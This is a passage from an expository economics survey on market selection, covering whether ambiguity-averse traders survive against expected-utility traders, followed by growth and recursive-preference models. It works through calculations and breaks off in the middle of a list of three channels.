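With logarithmic utility, a trader who is 1 percent richer can consume 1 percent more in every period from then on. In lifetime utility this is worth 1/(1 − β) times as much as consuming 1 percent more in a single period, where β is the discount factor. She therefore needs only a little extra wealth after a poor state to be as well off, over her whole life, as after a rich one. As her share shrinks, her effective odds on the poor state approach

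(1 + d)^(1 − β)

instead of 1 + d, provided that her set allows such odds. They are still above 1, so she still vanishes, but much more slowly. With da Silva's discount factor of one half and d = 0.1, the eventual loss falls from 0.0011 to about 0.0003 per period. With a discount factor of 0.95 it is about 0.000003, and her consumption takes some 240,000 periods to halve relative to the rival's. Even if resources double in the rich state, halving takes about 4,600 periods.

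The loss is larger when a bad outcome permanently lowers resources. In *Endogenous Aggregate Beliefs*, Alonso and Prado (2009) studied such an economy, in which total output grows by either 1 or 2 percent each period with equal probability. "Standard" traders know these probabilities. The ambiguity-averse traders are maxmin traders who consider probabilities from 0.3 to 0.7 and take their whole future into account. All traders have logarithmic utility and a discount factor of 0.98.

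How pessimistically the maxmin traders act depends on their share of the wealth. When they own more than about nine tenths of it, they can't avoid the aggregate risk, and their effective probability of low growth is 0.7. When they own very little, they hold only riskless bonds, and the effective probability is 0.5025. Alonso and Prado prove that at any share in between, the traders' expected share next period is smaller than their current share, and over time it declines toward zero.

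The maxmin traders lose wealth slowly because their effective belief is so close to the truth. Their survival, like that of the noise traders, depends on the expected logarithm of the ratio of next period's share to this period's. With an effective probability of 0.5025, that logarithm is about −0.000012 and stays there, so their share shrinks at a steady rate and takes about 57,000 periods to halve. Alonso and Prado also say that these traders keep some wealth for "a long, long time", but they attribute this to the rate of disappearance going to zero. Their evidence is that the expected ratio approaches 1 as the share shrinks, but this is true of any trader with a tiny share, however inaccurate their beliefs.

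Maxmin traders' influence on prices fades faster than their wealth. In this model, stock prices don't depend on who owns the stocks, but maxmin traders' pessimism raises the price of bonds by an amount proportional to their share of wealth multiplied by the error in their effective belief. Both factors fall together. If maxmin traders owned everything, stocks would return about 0.2 percentage points more than bonds per period. Once the standard traders own nearly everything, the difference is 0.0025 points. Most of the extra return that ambiguity aversion was meant to explain therefore disappears while maxmin traders still have money.

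In *Endogenous Aggregate Beliefs* (2024), the version published fifteen years later, Alonso and Prado concluded that differences in beliefs persist but that only the least ambiguity-averse investors affect prices in the long run. In the short run, ambiguity can drive many investors out of the stock market and strongly depress prices. If the long run takes tens of thousands of periods, the short-run result is probably more useful for understanding actual markets.

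### Less extreme forms of caution

In *On Asymptotic Behavior of Economies with Complete Markets*, da Silva (2011) says the maxmin model's most evident drawback is that it either includes a probability distribution fully or excludes it. Variational preferences avoid this by assigning distributions graded penalties, and da Silva examined whether traders with these preferences can survive.

In the two-state example, suppose that the penalty for a probability p of the poor state is

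e × |p − 1/2|

This penalty is zero at the truth and rises in a straight line on both sides, with a kink at 1/2. Suppose the trader takes the same fraction of total resources in both states, as an expected-utility trader with correct beliefs would. Her utility is then higher in the rich state by log(1 + d). Raising the probability of the poor state by one percentage point lowers her expected utility by 0.01 × log(1 + d) and adds 0.01 × e to the penalty. If e is greater than log(1 + d), no such increase makes the plan look worse, so the truth is her worst case. She acts on it and survives despite the aggregate risk.

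She insures fully only if the slope e exceeds 0.095 when d = 0.1, or 0.69 when d = 1. Below the threshold she insures partially. With d = 1 and e = 0.5, she consumes 1.65 times as much in the rich state as in the poor state. Under da Silva's one-period criterion, her effective probability of the poor state approaches 0.548 as her share shrinks, and she loses about 0.005 per period. Both she and the maxmin trader in the same economy vanish, though the maxmin trader loses more than ten times as much per period.

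da Silva generalizes the two outcomes in a pair of theorems. The first extends Condie's result. If there is aggregate risk, a maxmin trader whose set includes all distributions near the truth vanishes, and so does any variational trader with the same utility function whose penalties are nowhere higher than hers. In other words, a trader is in trouble if she attaches no penalty at all to distributions that differ slightly from the truth in any direction.

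The second theorem gives a condition for survival. From some date on, the penalty must be zero at the true distribution p*, and for every other distribution p it must be at least

S × max{|u(0)|, |u(ē)|} × ‖p − p*‖

where S is the number of states, ē is an upper bound on total resources, and ‖p − p*‖ is the largest difference between the two distributions in the probability of any event. Such a penalty outweighs any difference in utility that could arise between states, so the truth is always the worst case. The proof looks only one period ahead. For a trader who considers her whole future, the same argument works if the penalty is larger by a factor of 1/(1 − β).

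The theorem requires u(0), the utility of consuming nothing, to be finite. Square-root utility qualifies, but logarithmic utility does not, so da Silva's own example needs the separate calculation above. The theorem's slope requirement is also much stronger than necessary. If everyone has square-root utility and resources are either 1 or 2, the theorem requires a slope of about 2.8, while a slope of 0.41 is enough to make a trader who looks one period ahead act on the truth.

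These survivors are cautious only in a limited sense. With a slope of 0.5, the trader would start to insure if her consumption in one state would otherwise exceed 1.65 times that in the other. When resources vary by only 10 percent, she never reaches that point, so she behaves like an expected-utility trader with correct beliefs and her ambiguity aversion has no effect on prices. The kink must also be at a best guess that is as accurate as the rival's belief. If it were at 0.55 and the penalty were steep, she would act on 0.55 and vanish. This kind of caution therefore doesn't help people who don't know the odds.

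Traders who use the multiplier model, whose penalty is θ times relative entropy, seem to do better. da Silva finds that if u(0) is finite, a multiplier trader survives exactly when an expected-utility trader who believed her best guess would, whatever the size of θ.

But this result depends on how the penalty treats time. Da Silva's trader discounts future utility but not future relative entropy, so by date t the penalty has grown by a factor of β⁻ᵗ relative to utility, where β is the discount factor. If β is 0.95, the penalty is about 170 times as large relative to utility after 100 periods. A distribution that differs from the best guess by the same amount in every period has infinite relative entropy over an infinite future, so she disregards it. She worries only about temporary errors, and she worries less over time.

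Other versions of the model discount both. *Structured ambiguity and model misspecification*, for example, uses a penalty proportional to discounted relative entropy. The trader's concern is then as strong in period 1,000 as in period 1. In the two-state economy, a multiplier trader of this kind with logarithmic utility and a correct best guess acts forever as though the poor state were slightly more likely than it is. As her share shrinks, her effective odds approach (1 + d)ᵏ, where

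k = (1 − β)/(1 + θ(1 − β))

Since k is positive, she loses wealth at a steady rate and vanishes. A very small θ, meaning almost no trust in the guess, gives the same odds as the maxmin trader's. A large θ brings the odds close to 1, so she may last an extremely long time. da Silva's result for the multiplier model therefore applies mainly to traders who stop worrying that their guess is wrong.

### Whether caution or ignorance is to blame

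Guerdjikova and Sciubba object that Condie's comparison doesn't separate two differences between the traders. The expected-utility trader knows the true distribution, while the maxmin trader doesn't, so when the maxmin trader vanishes, the cause could be her dislike of ambiguity or her lack of information. The maxmin formula can't distinguish the two, because its set of distributions reflects both what she knows and how cautious she is. A well-informed but very cautious trader could have the same set as a poorly informed but less cautious one.

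The objection has some force, since expected-utility traders who have to learn the odds also vanish against rivals who know them from the start. But a maxmin trader can gain on a rival who has the odds wrong. In da Silva's example with d = 0.1, suppose the rival wrongly believes that the poor state has a probability of 0.4, and therefore loses 0.020 per period. While the maxmin trader's share is small, she insures fully at prices that reflect the rival's optimism. Her effective probability is 0.423, which is closer to the truth, so she loses only 0.012 and gains on the rival by about 0.8 percent per period.

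But she can't take over the market. If she owned nearly everything, she would have to bear the aggregate risk herself, which would make her effective probability 2/3 and her loss 0.059, and the rival would recover. So both traders survive and keep affecting prices. Condie's result therefore requires somebody in the market to know the odds, or at least to have more accurate beliefs than the maxmin trader's effective ones. That is a strong assumption in markets for assets whose odds are ambiguous.

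Lack of information doesn't fully explain why the maxmin trader loses. In the original example she loses because she pays too much for insurance, and she would still do so if someone told her the true probability but she didn't quite trust it. Guerdjikova and Sciubba also object that maxmin is an extreme form of ambiguity aversion, since the trader always uses the worst distribution in her set, so it can't show whether the degree of aversion matters. They instead use the smooth ambiguity model, in which both traders can have the same information and ambiguity can change how much the cautious one saves.

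## How extra saving can let ambiguity-averse traders survive and dominate

An ambiguity-averse trader can drive an expected-utility trader with correct beliefs out of the market if ambiguity makes her save enough. Guerdjikova and Sciubba proved this for traders who all have correct beliefs, the same information and the same discount factor. Like the maxmin trader, their ambiguity-averse trader acts on pessimistic probabilities and loses wealth through her bets. But ambiguity can also make her save more, and for some attitudes to ambiguity the extra saving adds more to her wealth than she loses through her bets.

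### Odds that nobody gets to see

The market has two layers of uncertainty. In each period, one of several probability distributions applies, and the state then occurs according to that distribution. Suppose the state is either good or bad, and a fair coin toss decides whether the chance of the good state is 0.3 (the low model) or 0.7 (the high model). The traders know this setup and see which state occurs, but they never see how the coin lands.

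They can therefore trade claims that pay in the good state, but not claims that pay if the coin picked the high model, because nobody could check whether payment was due. This doesn't matter to an expected-utility trader, who cares only about the overall chance of the good state, which is one half. In their 2012 draft, Guerdjikova and Sciubba point out that if all traders were expected-utility traders, the allocation would be Pareto optimal and the usual survival results would hold. The ambiguity-averse trader would like to insure against the low model, but she can do so only indirectly, by making her consumption depend less on the state.

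Whether the ambiguity persists depends on how often the coin is tossed. A single toss at the start fixes the model for good, so traders can learn it by watching the states, and the ambiguity vanishes. If the coin is tossed again every period, traders can't learn anything about the next model from past states, and the ambiguity persists. The 2015 article also lets the probability of each model depend on the current state, so that a bad year can make the low model more likely next year.

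### Splitting her choices into beliefs and patience

Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2009), in *Recursive smooth ambiguity preferences*, extended the smooth model to many periods. Write V for the value a trader gives to her consumption from some date on, and yₙ for the average of next period's V under model n. Then

Vₜ = u(cₜ) + β y*, where y* = φ⁻¹( Σₙ μₙ φ(yₙ) )

Here μₙ is the probability of model n, and φ is the curved function that expresses dislike of ambiguity. The number y* is a certainty equivalent, meaning that the trader is as happy with a future worth y* under every model as with her actual future, whose worth depends on the model.

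Now suppose she buys a little more of the claim on state s. At the plan she chooses, the cost and the gain must balance, so the price of the claim is

q(s) = β × [ Σₙ μₙ φ′(yₙ) πₙ(s) / φ′(y*) ] × uᵢ′(cₜ₊₁)/uᵢ′(cₜ)

where πₙ(s) is the probability of s under model n. This is the equation for an expected-utility trader, except that the expression in square brackets has replaced the trader's probability for s. For an expected-utility trader with correct beliefs, the bracket would be p(s) = Σₙ μₙπₙ(s), the true overall chance.

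The brackets for the different states needn't add up to one. Guerdjikova and Sciubba therefore split each bracket into two factors. The sum over all states is

κ = Σₙ μₙ φ′(yₙ) / φ′(y*)

and dividing each bracket by κ gives numbers that do add up to one:

p̂(s) = Σₙ μₙ φ′(yₙ) πₙ(s) / Σₙ μₙ φ′(yₙ)

These are her effective beliefs. They give extra weight to the models under which she does badly, because φ′ is larger where y is smaller. The other factor, κ, is the same in all states, so it acts exactly like a change in patience. Her effective discount factor is βκ, and κ can be called the saving factor.

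The survival comparison from the earlier sections then carries over. The rival, who has correct beliefs, has a survival index of log β. In a typical period, hers is

log β + log κ − R(p‖p̂)

The relative entropy R(p‖p̂) is the belief loss. It is positive unless she expects to do equally well under every model, so her bets never help her. She can make up for this loss only if log κ is positive and large enough. Both terms depend on her consumption plan and change over time, so her survival depends on their long-run averages.

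Gierlinger and Gollier (2010), in *Socially efficient discounting under ambiguity aversion*, note that even when u and φ are both strictly concave, the trader's problem can have several solutions, because y* needn't be a concave function of what she saves. This cannot happen if φ′/(−φ″), a measure of tolerance for ambiguity, is concave. The exponential, logarithmic and power functions that economists normally use satisfy this condition.

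### When ambiguity stops mattering

Suppose a single toss at the start picked the high model. After 20 periods with 14 good states and 6 bad ones, by Bayes' rule, the odds are about 880 to 1 in favor of the high model. The trader then has almost no doubt about the model, so κ is close to 1 and her effective probability of the good state is close to 0.7.

Beliefs converge fast enough for survival here because the list of models is finite. A Bayesian who starts with even odds on two models always gives the observed sequence of states at least half the probability that the right model gives it. An expected-utility trader with these beliefs therefore can't fall behind a rival who knew the right model from the start by more than a factor of two in relative marginal utility. Guerdjikova and Sciubba show that, for all the usual choices of φ, the distortion from ambiguity aversion shrinks at the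 same rate as the remaining doubt. So an ambiguity-averse trader survives if she is as patient as everyone else and initially gave the true model some probability. But she no longer perceives any ambiguity, and prices end up as they would be without her aversion to it.

She also survives if ambiguity persists but the economy has no aggregate risk. As in the maxmin case, everyone then insures fully at fair odds. Her future is worth the same after every state, and therefore under every model. This makes κ equal to 1 and her effective beliefs correct. Again she does not affect prices.

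The expected-utility trader could in principle bear all the aggregate risk, but insurance against the bad state would then be overpriced. A maxmin trader may still insure fully at such prices, but a smooth trader will always sell at least a little of the insurance instead, because a very small exposure to ambiguity does her almost no harm.

But a trader can bear risk without bearing ambiguity. Suppose one model gives three states probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, and another gives them 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. A plan worth 1, 2 and 3 in the three states is worth 2 on average under both models. A trader with this plan bears risk, but κ is 1 and her effective beliefs are correct. Guerdjikova and Sciubba therefore require ambiguity to be large as well as persistent, which in Beker's account means that investors can't insure against it. This condition holds automatically in the two-state example, because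 any plan that is better in the good state is also better under the high model.

### Why ambiguity can raise or lower saving

If a trader saves a little more, so that her future is worth a small amount k more under every model, her certainty equivalent y* rises by κk. When κ is above 1, each extra unit of future value raises y* by more than one unit, because it also makes the ambiguity easier for her to bear.

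In the two-model example, suppose her future is worth 1 under the low model and 2 under the high one, as it would be if its value were 2.75 after the good state and 0.25 after the bad one. With a logarithmic φ, the certainty equivalent is √2 ≈ 1.414, which is the average of 1.5 minus a discount for ambiguity of 0.086. If her future is worth 0.1 more under both models, the certainty equivalent rises by about 0.106, to 1.520, because the discount falls to 0.080.

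The discount falls because the logarithm has decreasing absolute ambiguity aversion. The coefficient of absolute ambiguity aversion is

A = −φ″/φ′

and it measures how much value a trader would give up to avoid a small, fixed amount of ambiguity. For the logarithm, A = 1/y, so a trader whose future is worth more minds a given gap between the models less. The power functions y^γ, with γ between 0 and 1, also have decreasing aversion.

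For the exponential function φ(y) = −e^(−αy), A is the constant α, so if both values rise by 0.1, the certainty equivalent also rises by exactly 0.1. Because φ′ = −αφ, the average of φ′ over the models is −α times the average of φ. The average of φ is φ(y*) by the definition of y*, so the average of φ′ is φ′(y*). The numerator and denominator of κ are therefore equal, and ambiguity has no effect on her effective discount factor.

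Ambiguity aversion can also increase with y. With φ(y) = 6y − y², which increases up to y = 3, a trader becomes more sensitive to ambiguity as her prospects improve. Adding 0.1 to both values then raises the certainty equivalent by only 0.095, so ambiguity discourages saving.

In their draft, Guerdjikova and Sciubba prove each of these results for particular families of functions. Gierlinger and Gollier prove a more general theorem in a paper about how heavily governments should discount the distant benefits of policies such as preventing climate change. They show that κ is at least 1 for every possible set of models if and only if absolute ambiguity aversion never increases with y, and at most 1 if and only if it never decreases. So people who dislike ambiguity don't always save more to protect themselves against it, contrary to a common intuition. Whether they do depends on how their dislike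 changes as they become better off.

Gierlinger and Gollier also find a "pessimism effect", which corresponds to the effective beliefs here. It can make saving more or less attractive in their problem, depending on the models and on attitudes to risk. In the survival problem, a departure from correct beliefs always makes it harder for the trader to survive.

### Gains and losses in a single period

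The table compares several traders in this example. Future values are 1 and 2, the two models are equally likely, and the true chance of the good state is 0.5. The maxmin trader considers the same two models. The saving gain is log κ, and the net effect is the trader's survival index minus the rival's.

| Ambiguity function | Saving factor κ | Saving gain | Effective chance of good state | Belief loss | Net effect |
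|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square root, √y | 1.030 | 0.030 | 0.466 | 0.002 | +0.028 |
| Logarithm, log y | 1.061 | 0.059 | 0.433 | 0.009 | +0.050 |
| Steep power function, −y⁻⁹ | 1.079 | 0.076 | 0.300 | 0.087 | −0.011 |
| Exponential, −e⁻ʸ | 1.000 | 0 | 0.408 | 0.017 | −0.017 |
| Quadratic, 6y − y² | 0.949 | −0.053 | 0.433 | 0.009 | −0.062 |
| Maxmin | 1.000 | 0 | 0.300 | 0.087 | −0.087 |

In the logarithmic row, φ′ is 1/y, which equals 1 under the low model and 1/2 under the high one, for an average of 0.75. At the certainty equivalent of 1.414, φ′ is 0.707, so κ = 0.75/0.707 ≈ 1.061. The low model gets two thirds of the effective weight, so her effective chance of the good state is (2/3 × 0.3) + (1/3 × 0.7) ≈ 0.433. This error loses her about 0.009 per period, far less than the 0.059 she gains by saving.

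The quadratic trader has the same effective beliefs as the logarithmic trader, and so makes the same mistake about the good state. But she falls behind because her ambiguity aversion increases with y, which lowers her saving. The exponential trader also falls behind, because nothing offsets her pessimism.

Stronger ambiguity aversion doesn't necessarily help a trader survive. The steep power function, which has ten times the relative curvature of the logarithm, raises her saving slightly more but makes her act almost as if the low model were certain. With still more curvature, the saving gain eventually shrinks toward zero and the belief loss approaches 0.087. These limits are the values in the maxmin row.

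These numbers are only illustrative. In equilibrium, the values under the two models depend on prices, her wealth and what she chooses to consume. The gap between 1 and 2 is also extreme. With a discount factor of 0.95, a saving factor of 1.061 would mean an effective discount factor of about 1.008, so she would give next period's utility more weight than this period's.

### Why prudence must be twice aversion

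The theorem in the 2015 article uses a second coefficient, ambiguity prudence:

B = −φ‴/φ″

In the theory of ordinary risk, prudence measures how strongly an uncertain future makes people save. Ambiguity prudence measures how strongly uncertainty about which model applies makes them save. It is high when φ′ rises steeply as y gets small, because a spread in the yₙ then raises the average of φ′. Ambiguity aversion is decreasing exactly when B is larger than A.

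Guerdjikova and Sciubba consider a market with large persistent ambiguity, where traders have correct beliefs and equal discount factors. If an ambiguity-averse trader has decreasing absolute ambiguity aversion and her prudence is more than twice her ambiguity aversion, she survives with probability one. If there is also aggregate risk, she drives out the expected-utility traders and determines prices in the limit. Traders with constant or increasing absolute ambiguity aversion survive only without aggregate risk, and in that case they do not affect long-run prices.

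The factor of two comes from comparing her saving gain with her belief loss. If the values yₙ differ only slightly, with variance v, then

saving gain ≈ ½ A(B − A) v

belief loss ≈ ½ A² r v

where r is the share of the variance in y that someone could predict from seeing the state. In the example, seeing the good state raises the probability of the high model from 0.5 to 0.7, so the expected value of y becomes 1.7. After the bad state it becomes 1.3. The variance of these two predictions is 0.04, compared with 0.25 for y itself, so r is 0.16.

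Ambiguity raises saving only if prudence exceeds A. To cover the belief loss as well, prudence must exceed A by at least rA. Since r is never above 1, prudence of at least 2A is enough whatever the models are. Less prudence is enough when the states provide little information about the models. In the example, with small differences in value, prudence of 1.16A would be enough.

The condition doesn't depend on the differences being small. The average net effect in a period is

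Σₛ p(s) log( E[φ′(y) | s] / φ′(y*) )

where E[φ′(y) | s] is the average over the models after updating their probabilities on s. The logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms. The net effect is therefore at least the average of log φ′(yₙ), minus log φ′(y*). When φ is the logarithm, log φ′(y) is simply −φ(y), so this lower bound is exactly zero. For other functions, the bound is never negative, for any set of values, precisely when B is at least 2A. The draft uses the same inequality, in the form that an arithmetic mean is at least as large as a geometric mean.

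For the logarithm, A = 1/y and B = 2/y, so prudence is exactly twice aversion, which is enough to meet the condition as Beker states it. The net effect is still positive if the values differ, because each model gives every possible state at least some minimum probability. The state therefore never identifies the model with certainty, and the inequality is strict. If the good state could occur only under the high model and the bad state only under the low one, the logarithmic trader's saving gain and belief loss would both be 0.059, and she would tie with the rival.

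Beker also interprets the condition as a comparison of two premiums. The ambiguity premium is the gap between the average of the yₙ and the certainty equivalent. The precautionary premium is the sure drop in y that would increase the desire to save by as much as the ambiguity does. His slides measure that desire by φ′, but with that measure the comparison requires only that B be at least A. The factor of two comes from using the logarithm of φ′ instead. With the logarithm, both premiums are 0.086 for the logarithmic trader in the example.

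### From the draft to the article

The published theorem is much stronger than the result in Guerdjikova and Sciubba's 2012 draft. The draft covered only the logarithm and the power functions with γ between 0 and 1, and showed that an ambiguity-averse trader with one of these functions survives "with positive probability and in expectations". She could therefore still vanish along some sequences of states. The draft also didn't show that the expected-utility trader vanishes, so the two might have continued to share the market.

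The draft had a similarly weak result in the other direction. It showed that the ambiguity-averse trader would vanish with positive probability if the two traders had identical resources and utility from consumption, and if aversion was constant or came from a class of functions with increasing aversion. The article replaces both statements with results that hold with probability one, and the list of functions with the condition on prudence.

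The form of ambiguity aversion matters especially when a trader is poor. Consuming nothing has a utility of zero in this model, so the values yₙ all become small as her consumption shrinks. An exponential trader reacts to the absolute differences between these values. As she gets poorer, the differences shrink, she behaves more and more like an expected-utility trader, and her losses slow down. She still vanishes because she never gains anything to offset those losses. A logarithmic trader reacts to the ratio between the values, which needn't approach 1 as she gets poorer, so ambiguity can keep pushing her to save.

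### What happens to the expected-utility trader

The expected-utility trader vanishes despite making better bets. With aggregate risk, the ambiguity-averse trader pays more for claims on the bad state than its probability justifies, and the expected-utility trader profits from selling them to her. Those profits would let the expected-utility trader dominate if saving had no effect.

But once the ambiguity-averse trader owns most of the wealth, interest rates reflect her effective discount factor, which is higher than the discount factor she shares with her rival. At those rates, the rival chooses to consume more early on and less later, like the impatient trader with correct beliefs in the standard market.

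Guerdjikova and Sciubba's trader survives with effective beliefs that stay wrong, so her ambiguity aversion can affect prices permanently. They suggest that this effect could explain why stocks have returned so much more than bonds, even in a market that started out with well-informed expected-utility traders. In the mechanism da Silva found, by contrast, steep penalties keep a variational trader's effective beliefs correct.

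### How large the effect could be

A theorem about the limit doesn't establish how long the process takes. Suppose total resources are 1 in the bad state and 2 in the good one, and the two models put the probability of the good state at 0.3 and 0.7, with a new coin toss each period. Both traders have square-root utility and a discount factor of 0.95. If a trader with logarithmic ambiguity aversion owns nearly everything, her future is worth about 24.06 under the low model and 24.22 under the high one. The difference is only 0.7 percent because next period's coin toss has no effect on later periods.

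Her saving gain is then about 0.000006 per period, and her belief loss is about 0.000001. The rival's consumption takes about 70,000 periods to halve relative to hers, although resources in the good state are double those in the bad one. Her effective chance of the good state is 0.4993, which is too close to one half to affect stock prices much. With a discount factor of one half, the rival's relative consumption halves in about 700 periods.

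The effect would be larger if bad states tended to persist, as the article's Markov version allows, because one bad draw would then lower the value of many future periods. But more curvature in φ wouldn't help much. In this example, the best power function raises the net gain to only about 1.9 times the logarithm's, and the net gain becomes negative once relative curvature exceeds about six times the logarithm's.

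### How far the assumptions reach

Among functions with constant relative ambiguity aversion, the condition on prudence holds only if that relative aversion is at most 1, its value for the logarithm. More averse traders may still survive if the state reveals little about the model, as the calculation with r shows, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. This restriction is awkward for explanations of asset prices that rely on strong ambiguity aversion.

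The model also assumes that consuming nothing gives zero utility, so that y is never negative and φ can be a logarithm or a power. Among the usual power utility functions, this limits relative risk aversion to values below 1, which excludes the logarithmic utility used in most of the earlier examples. As in the standard market, total resources must stay within fixed bounds.

Perhaps the most debatable assumption is that the ambiguity-averse trader knows the correct probability of each model. In the example, she knows that the coin is fair, so she could work out, as the expected-utility trader does, that the good state has a probability of one half. The ambiguity-averse trader is more like someone who dislikes a two-stage gamble with known odds than someone facing Ellsberg's urn with no information about its contents. The assumption separates caution from ignorance, but most people who worry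 about ambiguity do so because they lack information.

The draft leaves open whether she could also survive with wrong probabilities for the models. The survival index suggests that she sometimes could, because the gain from extra saving can offset some of the loss from wrong beliefs. For instance, a gain of 0.059 would offset the loss from acting as though the good state had probability one third when its true probability is one half. But wrong probabilities for the models would also change how much she saves, so the two effects need to be analyzed together.

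It is also unclear whether ambiguity aversion itself is what helps these traders survive. In *Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty and Recursive Models of Ambiguity Aversion*, Strzalecki (2013) studied a large class of models of this kind, in which a trader evaluates the uncertain future by a certainty equivalent and then discounts it. He proved that in all of them except maxmin and its special case, expected utility, people care when uncertainty resolves, even if they can't act on the information. They also care whether good and bad luck persists. An expected-utility trader is indifferent between a separate coin toss for $0 or $1 in every period and a single toss that decides between $0 forever and $1 forever. Among the ambiguity-averse traders in the models economists commonly use, only the maxmin trader is also indifferent.

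Strzalecki warns that it is therefore hard to tell whether the predictions of such models come from ambiguity aversion or from attitudes to time. The warning applies to survival, since the trader who dominates does so by saving. Caring about timing doesn't by itself produce the extra saving, because the exponential trader also cares about timing but doesn't save more. But Guerdjikova and Sciubba's theorem doesn't show that a dislike of unknown odds would have the same effect in a model without these attitudes to time. Klibanoff and colleagues also proposed a version of their preferences that is separable over time, but it lets people's plans become inconsistent as time passes. Guerdjikova and Sciubba left open whether traders with those preferences survive.

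## Growing economies, recursive preferences and the speed of selection

Most of the results so far assume that the economy's total resources stay within fixed bounds. In an economy that keeps growing, a trader's attitude to risk can determine whether they survive, as well as how fast they lose wealth. Standard utility functions use a single number for both how much a person dislikes risk and how much they mind uneven consumption over time. In models that separate the two, traders with inaccurate beliefs sometimes keep a share of the wealth forever, or take all of it. The smooth ambiguity model is closely related to these models, but the traders who benefit in them are mostly optimists, and ambiguity-averse traders tend to act like pessimists.

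### A survival index with growth

Yan (2008), in *Natural Selection in Financial Markets*, studied investors who disagree about the economy's average growth rate. An investor survives, Yan proved, if and only if they have the lowest survival index, which depends on patience, risk aversion and the accuracy of their beliefs. Suppose trader i has a discount factor βᵢ and a constant relative risk aversion γᵢ. The logarithm of total resources grows by g per year on average, with volatility σ, and the trader's growth forecast is wrong by ωᵢσ. The index is then

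−log βᵢ + γᵢg + ½ωᵢ²

The first term measures impatience, and the last is the relative entropy of the trader's beliefs when growth is normally distributed. Together they are Blume and Easley's index with the sign reversed, which is why the trader with the lowest value survives. The middle term is zero in an economy that doesn't grow.

In a growing economy, risk aversion works like impatience. For a trader with risk aversion γ, a 1 percent rise in consumption lowers marginal utility by about γ percent. Traders with a high γ therefore expect extra consumption to be worth much less in the richer future than it is today, so they consume more now and leave more of the future consumption to traders with a lower γ. In a shrinking economy, the effect would reverse.

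Li (2022), in *Three Essays in Macroeconomics and Finance*, a doctoral thesis at Simon Fraser University, reports that US consumption per person grew by about 2 percent a year between 1889 and 2009, with a standard deviation of 3.6 percent. These figures can serve as g and σ. Suppose an accurate trader has a relative risk aversion of 3, and an equally patient optimist has a relative risk aversion of 2 and overestimates growth by half a percentage point. The optimist's ω is 0.005/0.036 ≈ 0.139, so the error adds about 0.0097 to their index. Without the patience term, which is the same for both traders, the accurate trader's index is 3 × 0.02 = 0.060 and the optimist's is 2 × 0.02 + 0.0097 ≈ 0.050.

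The optimist dominates. The accurate trader's share eventually shrinks by about 0.0034 per year, which is the gap between the indices divided by that trader's risk aversion. At that rate, the share takes about 200 years to halve. Yan concludes that even slight differences in preferences can let an investor with persistently wrong beliefs take over the market.

### When accuracy still decides

If all traders have the same preferences, the middle term is the same for everyone and the most accurate trader wins. Kogan, Ross and colleagues (2009), in *Market Selection*, examined how far this result extends beyond constant relative risk aversion, using two traders with the same utility function in complete markets. If the mistaken trader's beliefs keep diverging from the accurate trader's, the mistaken trader vanishes whenever total resources or relative risk aversion is bounded.

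In complete markets, the ratio of the traders' marginal utilities follows the likelihood ratio of their beliefs. Let Lₜ be the logarithm of that likelihood ratio, which grows without limit as evidence accumulates against the mistaken trader. Let a(x) be absolute risk aversion at consumption x, and Dₜ total resources. If the mistaken trader consumes a share ε of the total, the logarithms of the two marginal utilities differ by

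∫ a(x) dx, from x = εDₜ to x = (1 − ε)Dₜ

The mistaken trader vanishes if, for every share ε, the long-run ratio of this gap to Lₜ stays below one. With constant relative risk aversion γ, the gap is γ log((1 − ε)/ε), which is constant over time, so Lₜ outgrows it and the trader vanishes however fast the economy grows. If relative risk aversion rises with consumption, the gap can grow faster than Lₜ, and large differences in marginal utility then correspond to small differences in consumption.

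In one of Kogan and colleagues' examples, traders' relative risk aversion equals their consumption once they consume more than one unit. Resources grow by 2 percent per period with a volatility of 5 percent, and the traders disagree by half a standard deviation. If resources start at 1 and shocks are at their median, the mistaken trader's share falls from one half to 0.014 percent after 100 periods. It then recovers to 21 percent after 200 periods and 43 percent after 300, and approaches one half. The accurate trader becomes more risk averse as they pull ahead, which lets the mistaken trader catch up. But both traders' relative risk aversion is above 100 by period 300 and keeps rising, which is a poor description of how people behave as they get richer.

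With steady growth and a constant forecast error, the mistaken trader vanishes if relative risk aversion rises more slowly than the logarithm of consumption, and survives if it rises faster. Kogan and colleagues call constant relative risk aversion a knife-edge case, because in the family (1 + x)^α any positive α up to 1 lets the mistaken trader survive. This overstates how fragile the case is, since the family leaves out functions that rise more slowly than the logarithm.

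Their theorem also covers people who judge their consumption against the economy's past. In one such example, the mistaken trader vanishes if growth has an upper limit but survives if growth is so prone to enormous jumps that its average is infinite. According to Li, the published version of the theorem, in Kogan, Ross and colleagues' *Market selection* (2017), restricts the form of utility only by requiring it to be separable over time.

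### Recursive preferences

Under separable utility, someone who strongly dislikes a gamble between feast and famine must equally dislike a feast this year followed by a famine next year. Larry Epstein and Stanley Zin proposed preferences in 1989 that allow the two attitudes to differ. One number, γ, still measures risk aversion. Another, ψ, the elasticity of intertemporal substitution, measures how willing a person is to shift consumption from one date to another when interest rates make it worthwhile. The value of a plan is

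Uₜ = [(1 − β)cₜ^(1−1/ψ) + βRₜ^(1−1/ψ)]^(1/(1−1/ψ)), where Rₜ = (Eₜ[Uₜ₊₁^(1−γ)])^(1/(1−γ))

Rₜ is the certain future value that the person likes as much as their uncertain future value. Economists call such preferences recursive, because today's value depends on tomorrow's. If γ = 1/ψ, these preferences reduce to separable expected utility. If γ is greater than 1/ψ, the person prefers uncertainty to resolve early.

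Borovička's *Survival and long-run dynamics with heterogeneous beliefs under recursive preferences* (2013), a draft of an article published in 2020, considers two traders who have the same recursive preferences but disagree about growth. Borovička examines what happens when one of them is nearly broke. Prices then depend only on the rich trader, so he can calculate whether the poor trader's wealth grows faster than the rich trader's. If each trader recovers when poor, both survive. If only one does, that trader dominates. If neither does, each has a positive chance of dominating.

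### Three channels

QuantEcon's *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics under Recursive Preferences*, an online lecture, works through Borovička's formulas. Suppose the rich trader is accurate and the poor trader's growth forecast is wrong by ωσ, where a positive ω means optimism. Three channels then determine the poor trader's wealth growth relative to the rich trader's:

- **Risk premium:** ωσ
- **Volatility:** −(ω/γ)(σ + ω/(2γ))
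- **Saving:** (ψ − 1)(ωσ + ω²/(2γ))

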